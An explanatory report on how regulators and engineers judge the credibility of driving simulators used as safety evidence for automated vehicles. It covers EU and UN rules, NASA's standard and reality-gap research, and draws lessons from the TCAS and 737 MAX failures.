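The depth of the review depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how much influence the simulated results have. Some tools need the full assessment and some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between. A simulator that replaces track tests of emergency braking would clearly need the full assessment.

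### Versions, people and data

The manufacturer has to store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, describe what changed between releases, and record each release's internal review and acceptance. Suppose its engineers replace the tyre model after the track test, and the simulated distance falls from 21 metres to 20. Without these records, an assessor could not tell that the track test had checked the older model.

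Ciuffo and colleagues suggest scoring each release from 0 to 4 by how similar it is to the last. A nearly identical version gets a 4 and a new model gets a 1. The score is a reasonable guide to how much of the old evidence still applies, but a corrected model can score lower than the faulty one it replaces.

The review includes staff expertise because people can misuse even a good simulation if they do not know its limits. The manufacturer has to show that it trains and evaluates both the team that validates the toolchain and the team that uses it. It can do this by following ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. If a supplier provides the tyre model, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts that model. The authority's role is less clear, because it is not allowed to "substitute its judgment" on the staff's expertise "with that of the manufacturer", which could mean either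 that it must judge for itself or that it must defer to the manufacturer.

Records of input data show which measurements the engineers used to build and check the model, and how good those measurements were. In the braking test, a speed sensor error of 0.2 metres per second changes the expected stopping distance by half a metre. As Ciuffo and colleagues point out, a model cannot be more accurate than the measurements behind it. The manufacturer also has to link every simulated result to the set-up that produced it, and be able to rerun a simulation with random elements and get exactly the same result.

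The regulation requires a record of how the engineers calibrated the model, that is, how they adjusted its parameters to fit measured data. It does not expressly require them to validate the model on different data. If they tune the deceleration until the simulation matches ten track runs, that match is weak evidence that the simulation would match an eleventh.

### Verification and sensitivity analysis

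Engineers begin verification by checking the program code, for example by comparing its results with an exact solution. They then estimate numerical errors. Most programs calculate motion in small time steps. If the program moves the car at the speed it had at the start of each step, the calculated braking distance is too long by half the initial speed times the length of a step. For a car braking from 14 metres per second, the error is 14 × 0.1/2 = 0.7 metres with steps of a tenth of a second, and 7 centimetres with steps of a hundredth of a second. The engineers also have to search the range of inputs for combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, such as a car that starts to roll backwards as it stops.

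Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. The simulated car needs an extra 1.6 metres to stop if the deceleration is 10 per cent lower, and an extra 0.7 metres if the delay is 10 per cent longer. The engineers should therefore measure the brakes with particular care. However, priorities set at one speed can be wrong at another. At 5 metres per second, the same changes add 0.20 and 0.25 metres, so the delay matters slightly more.

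More thorough methods of sensitivity analysis take many more runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares several. For a model with 20 uncertain inputs, changing each input once from a single starting point takes 21 runs. The Morris method repeats this from several random starting points, so using ten starting points takes 210 runs. Sobol indices also measure how much of the variation in the result comes from interactions between inputs, but they can easily take more than 20,000 runs. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the method.

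### Validation and uncertainty

The manufacturer has to define its measures and accuracy limits when analysing the toolchain, before validating it. Suppose it allows the simulated and real stopping distances to differ by up to 1 metre. In ten runs on a dry track, the real car stops in 21.4 metres on average, which is within 1 metre of the simulated distance, so the simulation passes. On wet asphalt, the simulated car stops in 24.5 metres and the real one in 26.6, a difference of 2.1 metres, so the simulation fails.

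A single measure can hide errors that cancel out. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second starts braking after 0.5 seconds and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in 21 metres. A simulation with a delay of 0.6 seconds and a deceleration of 7.78 metres per second squared gives the same distance, but at 25 metres per second it gives 55.2 metres instead of 57.1. The regulation's examples of measures include the moment when braking begins and the car's speed over time, and either would reveal an error even at the lower speed.

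The manufacturer then has to estimate how uncertain the simulated result is. Suppose the engineers know the deceleration to within 0.3 metres per second squared and the delay to within 0.05 seconds. These uncertainties correspond to about 0.6 and 0.7 metres of stopping distance. A second tyre model, built on different assumptions, gives a stopping distance that differs by 0.5 metres. If the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.6² + 0.7² + 0.5²), or about 1 metre.

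Some of this uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and further measurements can reduce it. The rest is random variation between runs, which engineers can estimate but not remove. Where the uncertainty is large enough to matter, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. In this example, the real car stopped 0.4 metres beyond the simulated distance on the dry track. The manufacturer might add that to the 1 metre of uncertainty and round up to a margin of 1.5 metres. A simulated car that stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian would then not pass.

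### Limits on use

The assessment defines an "envelope" of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the tool as evidence. In the example, the envelope covers dry, level asphalt and speeds near those of the track tests. It excludes wet roads until the engineers improve the tyre model and validate it again. Other parts of the regulations determine which uses of simulation an authority accepts within that envelope.

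The regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform in the same way in scenarios outside them, but it does not specify how far outside. A car manufacturer that tested braking at 50 kilometres per hour therefore has to make its own case that the model still works at 70. Aviation authorities, by contrast, set limits in feet on how far manufacturers can extend landing test results to higher airports.

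The manufacturer collects all this evidence in a "simulation handbook" for the authority. The authority must assess these documents and may also run physical tests of the complete toolchain. If it runs none, the assessment is based entirely on evidence that the manufacturer selected and measured.

### NASA's standard

Much of the European approach resembles an older NASA standard for spaceflight, and Ciuffo and colleagues took several of their scoring tables from its 2016 version. NASA wrote the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam with a model calibrated only on much smaller pieces, which was outside the model's envelope in the terms of the EU regulation.

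NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full version in 2008. As in the EU regulation, the amount of scrutiny depends on the consequences of a decision and the simulation's influence on it. Each project defines its own acceptance criteria, but a separate technical authority within the agency must approve them.

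The main change in 2024 split the credibility assessment into two parts. One covers the simulation's general capability, including its data, verification and validation. The other covers a particular set of results, including the inputs, the uncertainty and whether the simulation suited that use. For example, a braking simulator might be extremely well validated, but a particular result could still be worthless because somebody entered the wrong tyres. The EU regulation covers both parts in one framework, which makes it easier to overlook a poor individual result when the simulation's general record is good.

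The 2024 version also requires projects to track defects in their simulations, which the EU regulation does not list as a separate duty. A draft NASA handbook (2026) gives guidance on complying with the standard.

Barbedienne and colleagues, from a French research institute and companies including Renault and Stellantis, describe existing credibility frameworks, including NASA's, as "largely declarative". They mean that the frameworks rely on what developers report about their own models and give others few ways to check it. They find the EU regulation a useful baseline but general and qualitative. These criticisms are fair, though good records at least give an outside reviewer something to check.

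### False confidence and false alarms

The most direct way to test such an assessment is to check whether tests in simulators that pass it lead to the same verdicts as tests with real vehicles. Suppose a manufacturer runs the same 200 scenarios in simulation and on a track, with these hypothetical results.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
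| Passes in simulation | 8 | 172 |

The simulator and the track agreed in 184 of 200 cases (92 per cent), and each produced 20 failures. But the simulator missed eight of the failures that occurred on the track (false confidence) and predicted eight that did not occur there (false alarms). Comparing only the totals, as Waymo did when it checked its simulator, would have revealed neither problem.

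The manufacturer can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring more clearance in front of the pedestrian, but this will usually produce more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often each kind of disagreement occurs and publish sets of paired tests with all four counts.

Their survey cites experiments in which only some simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle. In others, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Simulators that agree may still share the same error.

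In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between real and artificial images. They had ten image generators produce a counterpart of each of 96 real street images, then gave the real and generated images to three perception systems. One estimates a steering angle, one marks the area where the car can drive, and one marks lane lines.

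The drivable areas that the perception system marked in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38 to 58 per cent on average (the area common to both, divided by the total area covered by either), depending on the generator. The generator with the best overlap produced pictures that differed most, on average, from the images they were meant to reproduce, so a more accurate picture did not guarantee a more realistic response from the system. The generators were research models, so these figures do not show how well a manufacturer's simulator would perform.

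### What researchers measure

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 222 (94 per cent) report some procedure for measuring the reality gap or validating an attempt to reduce it. But only 61 use more than one of the four kinds of measure, nine use at least three, and three use all four.

| Kind of measure | Studies that use it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
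| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as braking and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

One kind of measure can be enough for a narrow claim. A study of how rain affects a lidar sensor, for example, does not need to count collisions. But a safety claim depends on a chain of effects, because an error in the sensor model matters only if it changes how the car drives and that changes the test result. An unrealistic sky might not affect either. In the braking example, if the real camera detects the dummy 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, the stopping distance increases by 1.4 metres. If the simulated car had stopped 1 metre short of the dummy, the real car would hit it.

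A study can use several kinds of measure without establishing this chain, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the studies established it. They want researchers to change one thing at a time and record whether the verdict changes. The survey covers only peer-reviewed publications since 2018, so it may miss better work that manufacturers have kept private. Such work would help an authority that sees the results, but not an outsider who wants to know whether simulated tests are reliable.

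### Credible parts and an unreliable whole

Engineers often assemble a toolchain from models built by different teams and suppliers. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that the toolchain can be unreliable even if every model in it is credible, because errors that are acceptable individually can add up.

Suppose errors in the camera, brake and tyre models can each change the simulated stopping distance by up to 0.5 metres. If all three make the car stop too soon, the total error can reach 1.5 metres, which exceeds the 1-metre limit. Independent errors would often partly cancel, but models can share a bias, for instance if their developers all used data from the same new car.

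Models can also interact in ways that separate tests do not show. A car's front dips when it brakes, which tilts the camera. If one team validates the camera model on a level car and another validates the brake model without a camera, neither will find out whether the tilt makes the software stop detecting a pedestrian.

The EU regulation only partly deals with this problem. It requires the manufacturer to carry the uncertainties through the whole toolchain to the final result but does not specify a method. It also lets the manufacturer choose one or more things to validate, such as individual models, the sensor system or the integrated system. Validating only the parts could therefore be enough, unless the authority decides otherwise.

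Engineers need to know how much an entire model affects a simulation's final result, but none of the methods that Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed solves this problem. Most sensitivity analyses measure the effect of a single parameter. Suppliers may also deliver models in a sealed form to protect their designs. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing one model at a time with a simpler version and observing how much the final result changes, but they have not tested this idea.

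Track tests of the complete toolchain would be a more direct check, because they would include errors that add up and interactions between the parts. They are expensive and cover only the conditions tested, but there is a good case for requiring at least a few when a simulation replaces emergency braking tests.

### The same output for different reasons

Even when a complete simulation toolchain produces the same results as track tests, it can do so for the wrong reason. A perception system might find the correct steering angle on a real road from the lane markings, but find the same angle in simulation from a pattern in the artificial sky. The simulated test would then provide little evidence of how the system would perform with faded lane markings.

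Safaei and colleagues look for such cases by finding a small change to an image that shifts the system's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change form a map of the parts of the image the output depends on. They make this map for the real image and its generated counterpart, then compare the two.

They first tested whether the method could detect a known wrong reason for a steering angle. They trained one copy of the steering system to read the angle from a small patch added to the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original system, which meant that comparing outputs alone could not distinguish them. The map for the copy that used the patch was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road.

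The main experiment produced weaker evidence. Ten generators, three perception systems and 96 image pairs gave 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them, or 14.8 per cent, the generated image ranked high for similarity and matching output, but the two maps ranked among the more different ones. If the two rankings were unrelated, 13.5 per cent of comparisons would fall into this group. The group is defined by rankings within the experiment, not by a fixed standard of safety, so 14.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often simulations mislead. The result suggests that matching outputs are a poor guide to whether the system used the same parts of the image.

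The maps are also uncertain. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method to identify the important pixels, its results agreed closely with those of the first for drivable areas but only weakly for steering and lane lines. They recommend using the comparison to select suspicious scenes for closer inspection. A large difference between the maps is a reason to question a simulated test, but a small difference is not enough to show that the system is safe.

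## What vehicle regulators accept simulation for

What a manufacturer may prove with a credible simulator depends on what is being approved. Under EU law, manufacturers may replace certain physical tests of ordinary vehicle parts with calculations. For automated driving, regulators accept simulated results about a much wider range of situations, but generally want track tests, road tests and audits as well.

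### Replacing a specified test

Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lists 19 subjects for which manufacturers may use virtual tests, such as door latches, mirrors, towing devices and the bars that stop a car from sliding under a lorry. Often, they may use simulation for only part of an approval. For example, they may calculate the area that windscreen wipers sweep, but must do the other wiper tests physically. The list also allows manufacturers to simulate the rollover of a complete bus instead of tipping over a real one.

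The manufacturer has to check the model against a physical test and show that the results are comparable. A validation report then goes to the approval authority, which can ask for a new validation if the model or software changes. The technical service, an organisation that carries out tests on the authority's behalf, can ask for the simulation software or access to it, and so can run the calculation itself.

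These rules work because each subject they cover has a defined test with a measurable result. The strength of a bus frame depends on its structure, and a physical test can show whether the model correctly predicts how the frame bends. Driving software has no equivalent test, because the outcome also depends on what other road users do.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, developed a method that combines several kinds of evidence. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development, lists the method's elements as a scenario catalogue, simulation, track tests, real-world tests, an audit, and monitoring and reporting in service.

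Track tests add real brakes and sensors to simulation, and road tests add unscripted traffic. Auditors examine how the company finds and corrects faults, and reports from vehicles in service can reveal problems that the other checks missed. According to ASAM, some questions, such as whether the virtual tests are trustworthy, need more than one of these methods to answer.

However, the elements are not fully independent. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023) notes that they are closely linked to scenarios. If the manufacturer's scenario list omits a situation, the simulations and track tests will probably both omit it, leaving only road tests and service reports to reveal it.

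UN Regulation 157, from 2020, applied an early form of this approach to automated lane keeping. It allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road, but not as a substitute for its physical tests. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which perform only part of the driving, according to EUR-Lex. A manufacturer seeking approval under it does not have to show that the car can drive safely without a human driver.

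### Tests an EU authority has to see

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles allows type-approval tests to be run in simulation, on a track and on public roads. But approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation lists. The approval authority must conduct or witness at least those tests, except any outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

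| Test | What the vehicle has to do |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Stay steadily in its lane for at least 5 minutes, including with another vehicle close beside it |
| Obstacles | Avoid a stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, among others |
| Harmless objects | Not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for a manhole lid or small branch |
| Vehicle ahead | Avoid a collision when that vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more |
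| Road layouts and traffic rules | Handle junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and officers' signals on real roads |

The authority chooses the speeds, positions and road curvature, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for only one version of each test. The authority must also check how the vehicle responds to faults by feeding components the signals a failure would produce.

Simulation is most useful for conditions between those tested physically. An authority might watch a car stop for a dummy pedestrian at two speeds in daylight, while the manufacturer relies on simulated runs to show that the car also stops at other speeds and at dusk. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in every condition that could occur within the ODD but that nobody tests physically.

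A small number of physical tests can reveal widespread errors in the simulated results, but will probably miss rare ones. If the simulator wrongly predicts whether the car will pass in 10 per cent of scenarios, and the authority repeats 20 randomly chosen scenarios on a track, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If the simulator is wrong in 1 per cent of scenarios, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The authority would learn most by asking for the simulated result before each run, because a car that passes on the track might still have behaved quite differently in the simulator.

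The manufacturer does not have to send the authority its validation plans and results or its confidential hazard analyses, but it must let the authority inspect them, for example at the manufacturer's offices. It also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it manages safety throughout the vehicle's life. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the manufacturer does not promptly deal with serious breaches. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

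EU law also limits the number of vehicles that can enter service on this evidence. According to the European Commission's March 2026 amendment, manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The amendment opens the way to unlimited registrations only for automated valet parking.

The limit on vehicle numbers reduces the harm if a simulation was wrong, but it also slows the collection of evidence from vehicles in service. If 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, they cover about 5.5 million hours a year. By the rule of three, they would need about five and a half years without a death to support the EU's indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours.

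### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, for automated driving systems (ADS) in general. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the approach as technology-neutral and performance-based, meaning the rules set the results a vehicle must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer.

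There are two texts because each falls under a different treaty. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's type approvals. A 1998 agreement also includes countries without type approval, notably the United States. Its members are expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of a global technical regulation, or to explain in writing why they cannot. Regulation 26 therefore does not by itself change the law in any country.

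Regulation 185 is not yet binding either. The United Nations notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected by then. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* projected that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice sets a later date for Regulation 185.

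Both texts centre the assessment on the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, adds that regulators would judge whether the test environments, including simulators, are suitable. They could also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

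*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring test coverage, quotes several of Regulation 185's requirements. The manufacturer has to explain how it finds and selects scenarios, and which measures and targets it uses to establish "reasonable" coverage of the ODD and its boundaries. Assessors check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Simulation can therefore cover conditions missing from the road tests, such as snow, if the assessor accepts that the simulator represents them well enough.

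The passages of the regulation that Foretellix quotes require more than a mileage total, but they do not support its further conclusion that miles driven are not evidence. Real-world tests remain one of the three kinds of evidence that the assessor considers.

None of these passages gives a figure for reasonable coverage. The manufacturer proposes a target and the assessor decides whether it is enough, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. A guidance document could make these decisions more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) indicates that WP.29 may not adopt it until March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect on schedule, the first applicants and assessors will have only a draft.

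Assessors can also run tests to confirm claims in the safety case. The European Commission proposed an explanation of this provision in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. The assessor chooses scenarios to suit the vehicle's features, ODD and safety case, and may test the vehicle inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. These tests may be virtual, as long as they stay within the toolchain's capabilities.

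In virtual confirmation, the assessor can choose new cases, which helps to check whether the manufacturer left out difficult ones. It is a poor check on the simulator itself, because the assessor's tests would contain the same modelling errors as the manufacturer's. An assessor who doubts the tyre model, for example, needs to test a real car on a track.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the United Kingdom found gaps in Regulation 185 for the drafters to fix: some requirements have no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan has raised a separate concern about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Such a model's behaviour is hard to explain or reproduce, which makes it harder to tell whether a pass in simulation will hold under slightly different conditions.

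### Who sees the evidence and who can reject it

| Jurisdiction | Who sees the simulation evidence before sale or deployment | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The approval authority and its technical service | The approval authority, before sale |
| Other countries recognising a Regulation 185 approval | Mainly the authority that granted the approval | Mainly the authority that granted the approval |
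| United States, federal level | Nobody outside the company has to see it | The federal regulator can act against defects after sale |
| California | State agencies, to the extent that permit applications include it | State agencies can refuse or suspend a permit |
| United Kingdom | The approval authority and the transport department | Either can withhold its permission |
| China | The industry ministry, when it assesses a vehicle for admission | The ministry, before sale |

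Mutual recognition spares manufacturers from repeating tests in dozens of countries, but it means that one authority's judgement of a simulation applies in all of them. During the drafting of Regulation 185, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country with strict assessors may therefore have to accept a decision made by less experienced ones.

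In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no type-approval process for reviewing simulations. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft global rules, including their technical feasibility, any conflicts with federal standards and their possible effects on innovation. NHTSA has since begun work on new guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case and advanced test methods among the possible chapters. Though voluntary, the guidance may improve the evidence that companies prepare.

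Binding rules may follow. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published in September 2026, promises to set the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency and to cut red tape. Under self-certification, manufacturers would still judge their own compliance, but NHTSA would have a specific requirement to enforce.

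California fills part of the gap with permits. A company needs one from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it tests or deploys driverless cars on public roads, and the department can later suspend the permit. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A permit is narrower than a type approval because it covers one company's operations in one state, but it lets officials refuse a company before its cars reach the public.

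The United Kingdom is adding a national step to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. A vehicle with a valid UN approval could then still fail to qualify as self-driving in Britain.

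China takes part in the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so it does not have to recognise UN approvals. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. The added detail would leave less to assessors' judgement, but manufacturers may have to produce separate evidence for China.

### The dispute over independent review

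Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, welcomed the draft global rules in its comments to NHTSA but warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Under the draft, authorities could examine the safety case and run confirmatory tests. If the United States adopted the safety case without these checks, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough for public roads. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment, either under NHTSA's direction or by outside experts.

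Consumer Reports also objects to the standard that the vehicle has to meet. The draft requires an ADS to be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, and Consumer Reports wants objective criteria for measuring this. Such criteria matter particularly for simulated tests, because which crashes count as preventable can depend on the model of a careful driver, so a company that chooses the model partly determines its own result.

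The warning is more serious for simulations than for most other safety evidence, because NHTSA can buy a car and repeat a crash test but cannot repeat a simulated test without the company's driving software, scenarios and vehicle models. EU law gives technical services access to the simulation tools even for wiper and bus-frame calculations. Outside reviewers of a US safety case would need a similar right of access to do much more than read the company's summary.

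Independent review has limits too. In the EU, manufacturers select the evidence an authority sees and can choose which member state's authority to apply to. Review bodies also need staff who understand both driving software and simulation, and companies can usually pay such people more. These limits are reasons to give reviewers more resources and access, but not to leave the decision to the manufacturer alone.

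Carmakers support the new rules as a whole. Their international association, OICA, praised how the rules connect countries with different certification systems, but it has been less keen on extra reviewers. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS session 13* describes a proposed amendment to Regulation 157 that would require an authority approving automated lane keeping for several territories to notify the authorities there at least 30 days in advance. OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, oppose compulsory notice but would support sharing safety documents and lists of the territories where the system complies. Under that alternative, foreign authorities would receive information but have no fixed period to raise objections before approval.

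Some authorities want to rely more on company processes. The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers have a management system for AI, covering training data, model changes and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to approve each model update. That would suit software that changes every few weeks. But an audited process can still produce a faulty update, and perhaps no one outside the company would have reviewed its simulated tests.

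WP.29 is also discussing whether to allow virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests across its regulations, far beyond the 19 subjects in EU law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom and the European Commission base their proposal on Regulation 185, while OICA has proposed its own multi-layered approach. They have not yet agreed on how credible a simulation must be, what safety margins it needs, or what qualifications authorities and technical services must have to judge it.

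## What operation revealed that simulation had missed

Simulated tests have missed dangers in aircraft and driverless cars because people did not behave as the model assumed, because the tests left out a situation, or because hundreds of vehicles failed together in a situation each could handle alone. Reports from service revealed these failures, though in some cases engineers or officials already had a warning and the correction came late.

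### TCAS advisories that did not reverse

TCAS resolves a conflict by issuing resolution advisories (RAs) that tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, which can fail if one pilot does the opposite. Version 7.0, completed in 2000, could therefore reverse both RAs during an encounter. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* why this did not always work. The software kept an RA as long as it calculated that the RA would resolve the conflict, and the calculation assumed that the pilot of its own aircraft was obeying. It also did not reverse an RA while the two aircraft were at almost the same altitude. If both aircraft descended from the same level at similar rates, they stayed at almost the same altitude and TCAS did not reverse the RAs.

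On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany when a controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, but the Tupolev's crew continued down. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

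The German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), names the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the RA as the immediate causes. It also criticises contradictory rules on TCAS and a control centre that let one controller work alone at night. The missing reversal was therefore only one contributor. Chabert's *SIR Final Report* (2004) notes that TCAS met its specification but the reversal function did not achieve its purpose. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev's crew were already doing. If it had come early enough, it might well have prevented the collision.

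EUROCONTROL's analysts had found this fault in early 2000, before the accident, by simulating pilots who followed a late instruction from a controller instead of their RA. They drafted a correction the same year. Real cases followed in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany before Überlingen. Service records showed that such encounters happened in practice, and roughly how often.

The estimate that Zeitlin and colleagues describe starts with one airline, which had two such events in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 per million hours. Analysts calculated from the miss distances in known events that 0.46 per cent would end in a collision. Multiplying the rate by this share gives 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or about one every four years in Europe. Because the rate is based on only two events, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.57 to 17 per million hours, which would mean anything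 from one collision a year to one every 30 years.

### Correcting the software and the pilot model

The fault came from the assumption that pilots comply. Radar recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a fairly large share moved the wrong way. The revised correction, CP112E, made the software monitor whether its own aircraft was complying and, if not, use the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its calculations. It also relaxed the rule against reversing at the same altitude.

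Several teams tested the change in Monte Carlo simulations in which one pilot ignored every resolution advisory (RA). Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar later tested the complete new version at Lincoln Laboratory, using 500,000 encounters from the laboratory's 2008 model (*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, 2009).

| Encounter model | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio with the change |
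|---|---|---|
| Older US model | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European model | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO standard model | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| Lincoln's 2008 US model, complete version 7.1 | 9.85% | 9.61% |

The reduction ranges from 2 to 24 per cent, depending on the encounters. In a model made up of encounters prone to this fault, CP112E cut NMACs by 46 per cent. A risk ratio averaged over all traffic, such as the 9.85 per cent for version 7.0, can hide a serious fault because the encounters that trigger it are a small part of the total.

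Espindle and colleagues also compared the two versions encounter by encounter, which makes the benefit much clearer. When one pilot did not respond, version 7.1 prevented 187 NMACs per billion flight hours that version 7.0 would have allowed, about 30 times the 6.3 that occurred only with version 7.1. When both pilots responded, the risk ratio fell only from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent.

Version 7.1 also replaced an instruction that pilots had misunderstood. Version 7.0 told them to "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" when they needed to climb or descend more slowly. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that crews did the opposite in nearly 5 per cent of cases in which this was the first RA. In 2003, an Airbus crew over France who should have slowed their climb to 1,000 feet per minute increased it to more than 6,000, and passed another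 Airbus at a distance of 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. The wording had itself replaced an earlier phrase that pilots had misunderstood. Version 7.1 changed it to "Level off, level off". Simulations with the standard pilot could not have found this problem, because the standard pilot is modelled as always responding correctly to the instruction.

Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two faults together would cause one collision in Europe every three years, and that version 7.1 would reduce this to one every 12 years. EUROCONTROL's *Collision Risk Due to TCAS Safety Issues* (2010) used another 3.4 million flight hours to revise the estimate for the faults to one collision every 7.5 years. The original estimate was probably too high, because EUROCONTROL's 2022 study of ACAS Xa gives one collision every three years for European traffic with no avoidance system,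 and TCAS would have been of no use if its own faults had caused that many. Even the revised rate was about ten times what authorities tolerate from equipment faults.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and this happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

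*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how Boeing had tested an unintended MCAS activation with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the activation. In the real aircraft, that failure also shook the control column continuously to warn of a stall and produced alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

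Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct the trim immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which determined how much protection the design needed. The assumptions were wrong, but they followed FAA guidance, so the regulator had made the same error.

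Three crews faced the failure in service, and each reacted differently. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then left it off and the aircraft landed safely. The crew of the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the trim off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the crash.

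Boeing's tests used real pilots rather than a crude computer model of a person, but gave them an easier problem than the one they would face in the air. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and asked the FAA to require such an assessment for other airliners too. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

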